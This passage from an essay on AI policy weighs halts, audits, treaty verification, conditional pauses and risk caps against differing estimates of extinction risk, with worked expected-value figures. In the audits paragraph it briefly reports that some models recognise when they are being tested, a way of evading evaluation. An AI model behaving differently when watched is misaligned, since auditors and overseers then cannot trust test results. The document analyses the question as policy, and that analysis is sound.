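At the other end, someone might put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and want a long halt to prevent it. Even a perfect halt would gain at most 0.00094, which justifies about five weeks if delay loses 0.01 a year, or eleven months at Greta's 0.001. A longer halt needs another reason, such as fear of unemployment or concentrated power, or a belief that delay loses practically nothing. Doubt about the estimate can also justify it. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the pessimists are right about a 20% risk should estimate the overall risk at about 2%, which is not negligible.

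The easiest inconsistency to fall into is trusting warnings while planning to ignore them, because the plan is seldom explicit. If warnings come before a catastrophe 90% of the time but nobody acts on them, releasing in steps removes none of the risk. A developer who relies on continuity to provide warnings needs to name who can stop a release and what evidence would make them do it. If the developer's rule for stopping lapses when a competitor is reckless, it ensures that warnings are acted on only while competitors behave responsibly.

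People who expect a sudden jump in capabilities make a closely related mistake if they wait for a visible danger before negotiating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects waiting because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and because AI that automates research could make up for limits on chips. It also warns that a five-year pause might not be enough. They could still defend waiting if governments would sign only after some shock short of catastrophe, but they would have to explain where that shock will come from.

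A government that fears a rival's victory would also find it hard to justify neglecting security. In Gan's two-country model, the follower makes most of its early progress by copying, so a leader that races without protecting its discoveries helps its rival advance too. If secrecy wouldn't work, the leader's lead will be brief however fast it goes, which makes racing less useful.

The last case is someone who opposes treaties because, they say, nobody could verify one, but who also opposes funding verification tools. The unstated premise is usually that even a verified treaty would be bad, for instance because it would give governments too much control over computing. That objection is serious, but better inspection technology wouldn't answer it, so people who hold it should stop giving the risk of cheating as their reason.

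### Measures that suit several profiles

People with very different forecasts already agree on some policies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Kokotajlo, Lifland, their co-author Thomas Larsen, and their critics Narayanan and Kapoor. All five want developers to be transparent about safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have the expertise to follow what companies are doing. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so both camps can watch for that.

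Audits do well in most rows of the table. If they remove 30% of the risk and delay AI by one month, they are worthwhile when the default risk is above 0.3%, assuming a loss of 0.01 per year of delay. If AI turns out to be safe, the one-month delay will have caused one thirty-sixth of the loss from a three-year pause. The 30% estimate is the weak point, since some models recognise when they are being tested.

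Building government expertise costs even less. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates AI models. At $10 million per statistical life, preventing nine deaths a year would cover that $84 million. The office could do that through its work on ordinary cyberattacks, even if there were no risk of extinction.

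Disclosure is harder to match to particular beliefs and values. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, so openness would restore an old norm. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* states the hope in its subtitle, "learn what's scary and stop doing that". But rivals can read published methods too, so someone who supports racing should prefer confidential reports to a regulator, and could accept full publication only if rival countries were also publishing.

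Research on verification helps nearly everyone who would consider a treaty, including people like Ben, who race only because they think no treaty is available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) breaks the job into three tasks:

- finding the computers used for AI;
- checking that known computers aren't running a large training run;
- confirming that the results of model tests are authentic.

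It adds that the United States may not need international cooperation if export controls and strong security keep it ahead. If the worry about AI is wrong, the main losses are money and secrets. Gan's model includes only the money, and he notes that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival can also weaken the country being inspected. Some verification methods are still far from practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates a 500,000-fold computing overhead and notes that existing cryptographic proofs don't keep a model's design private.

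A conditional pause, which starts only if a trigger fires, does well for people who are unsure how dangerous AI is. Suppose the default risk is either 20% or 1%, and the trigger fires 90% of the time in the dangerous case and 10% of the time in the safe one. Suppose also that a three-year pause removes 60% of the risk, with a loss of 0.01 a year. If the two cases are equally likely, pausing on the trigger gains 0.036, compared with 0.029 for pausing immediately. In the safe case, the conditional pause loses 0.002 on average and the immediate one loses 0.024. Someone who is more than about 73% sure of the dangerous case still does better by pausing immediately. The trigger also has to fire early. If it fires so late that the pause removes only 20% of the risk, the gain falls from 0.036 to 0.002.

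AI Futures prefers a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, though it warns that such a regime needs more preparation and may be difficult to run competently. It gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies that stayed at the limit for 18 months would together create a 42% risk, so this cap suits people who think the risk without it is much higher. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% would expect companies to reach the cap rarely and the delay to be small. But if assessors overestimate the risk, the cap could delay safe systems. In Gan's model of a single company, the cheapest way to meet a strict ceiling by doing safety research first takes 7.5 months and deprives customers of 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. That loss would bring no benefit if the systems had been safe all along.

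Some lawyers want governments to build such powers now and mostly hold off using them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while officials gain the information and authority to regulate competently later. Bullock (2026) argues that this prepares institutions for developments nobody has foreseen. The strategy suits the people who put the risk at 3% and 0.2%, who lose little by it. It suits the person at 90% badly, because it assumes that building the capacity will take years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is as likely as not to automate its own research by the end of 2028. If it does, officials may gain the power to stop it too late to use it. Carlsmith also wants governments to be able to restrain AI, and accepts that the trade-offs could later weigh against any restraint actually available. A person can hold both views, provided they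 would also restrain AI early if it were moving too fast for the capacity to be ready.
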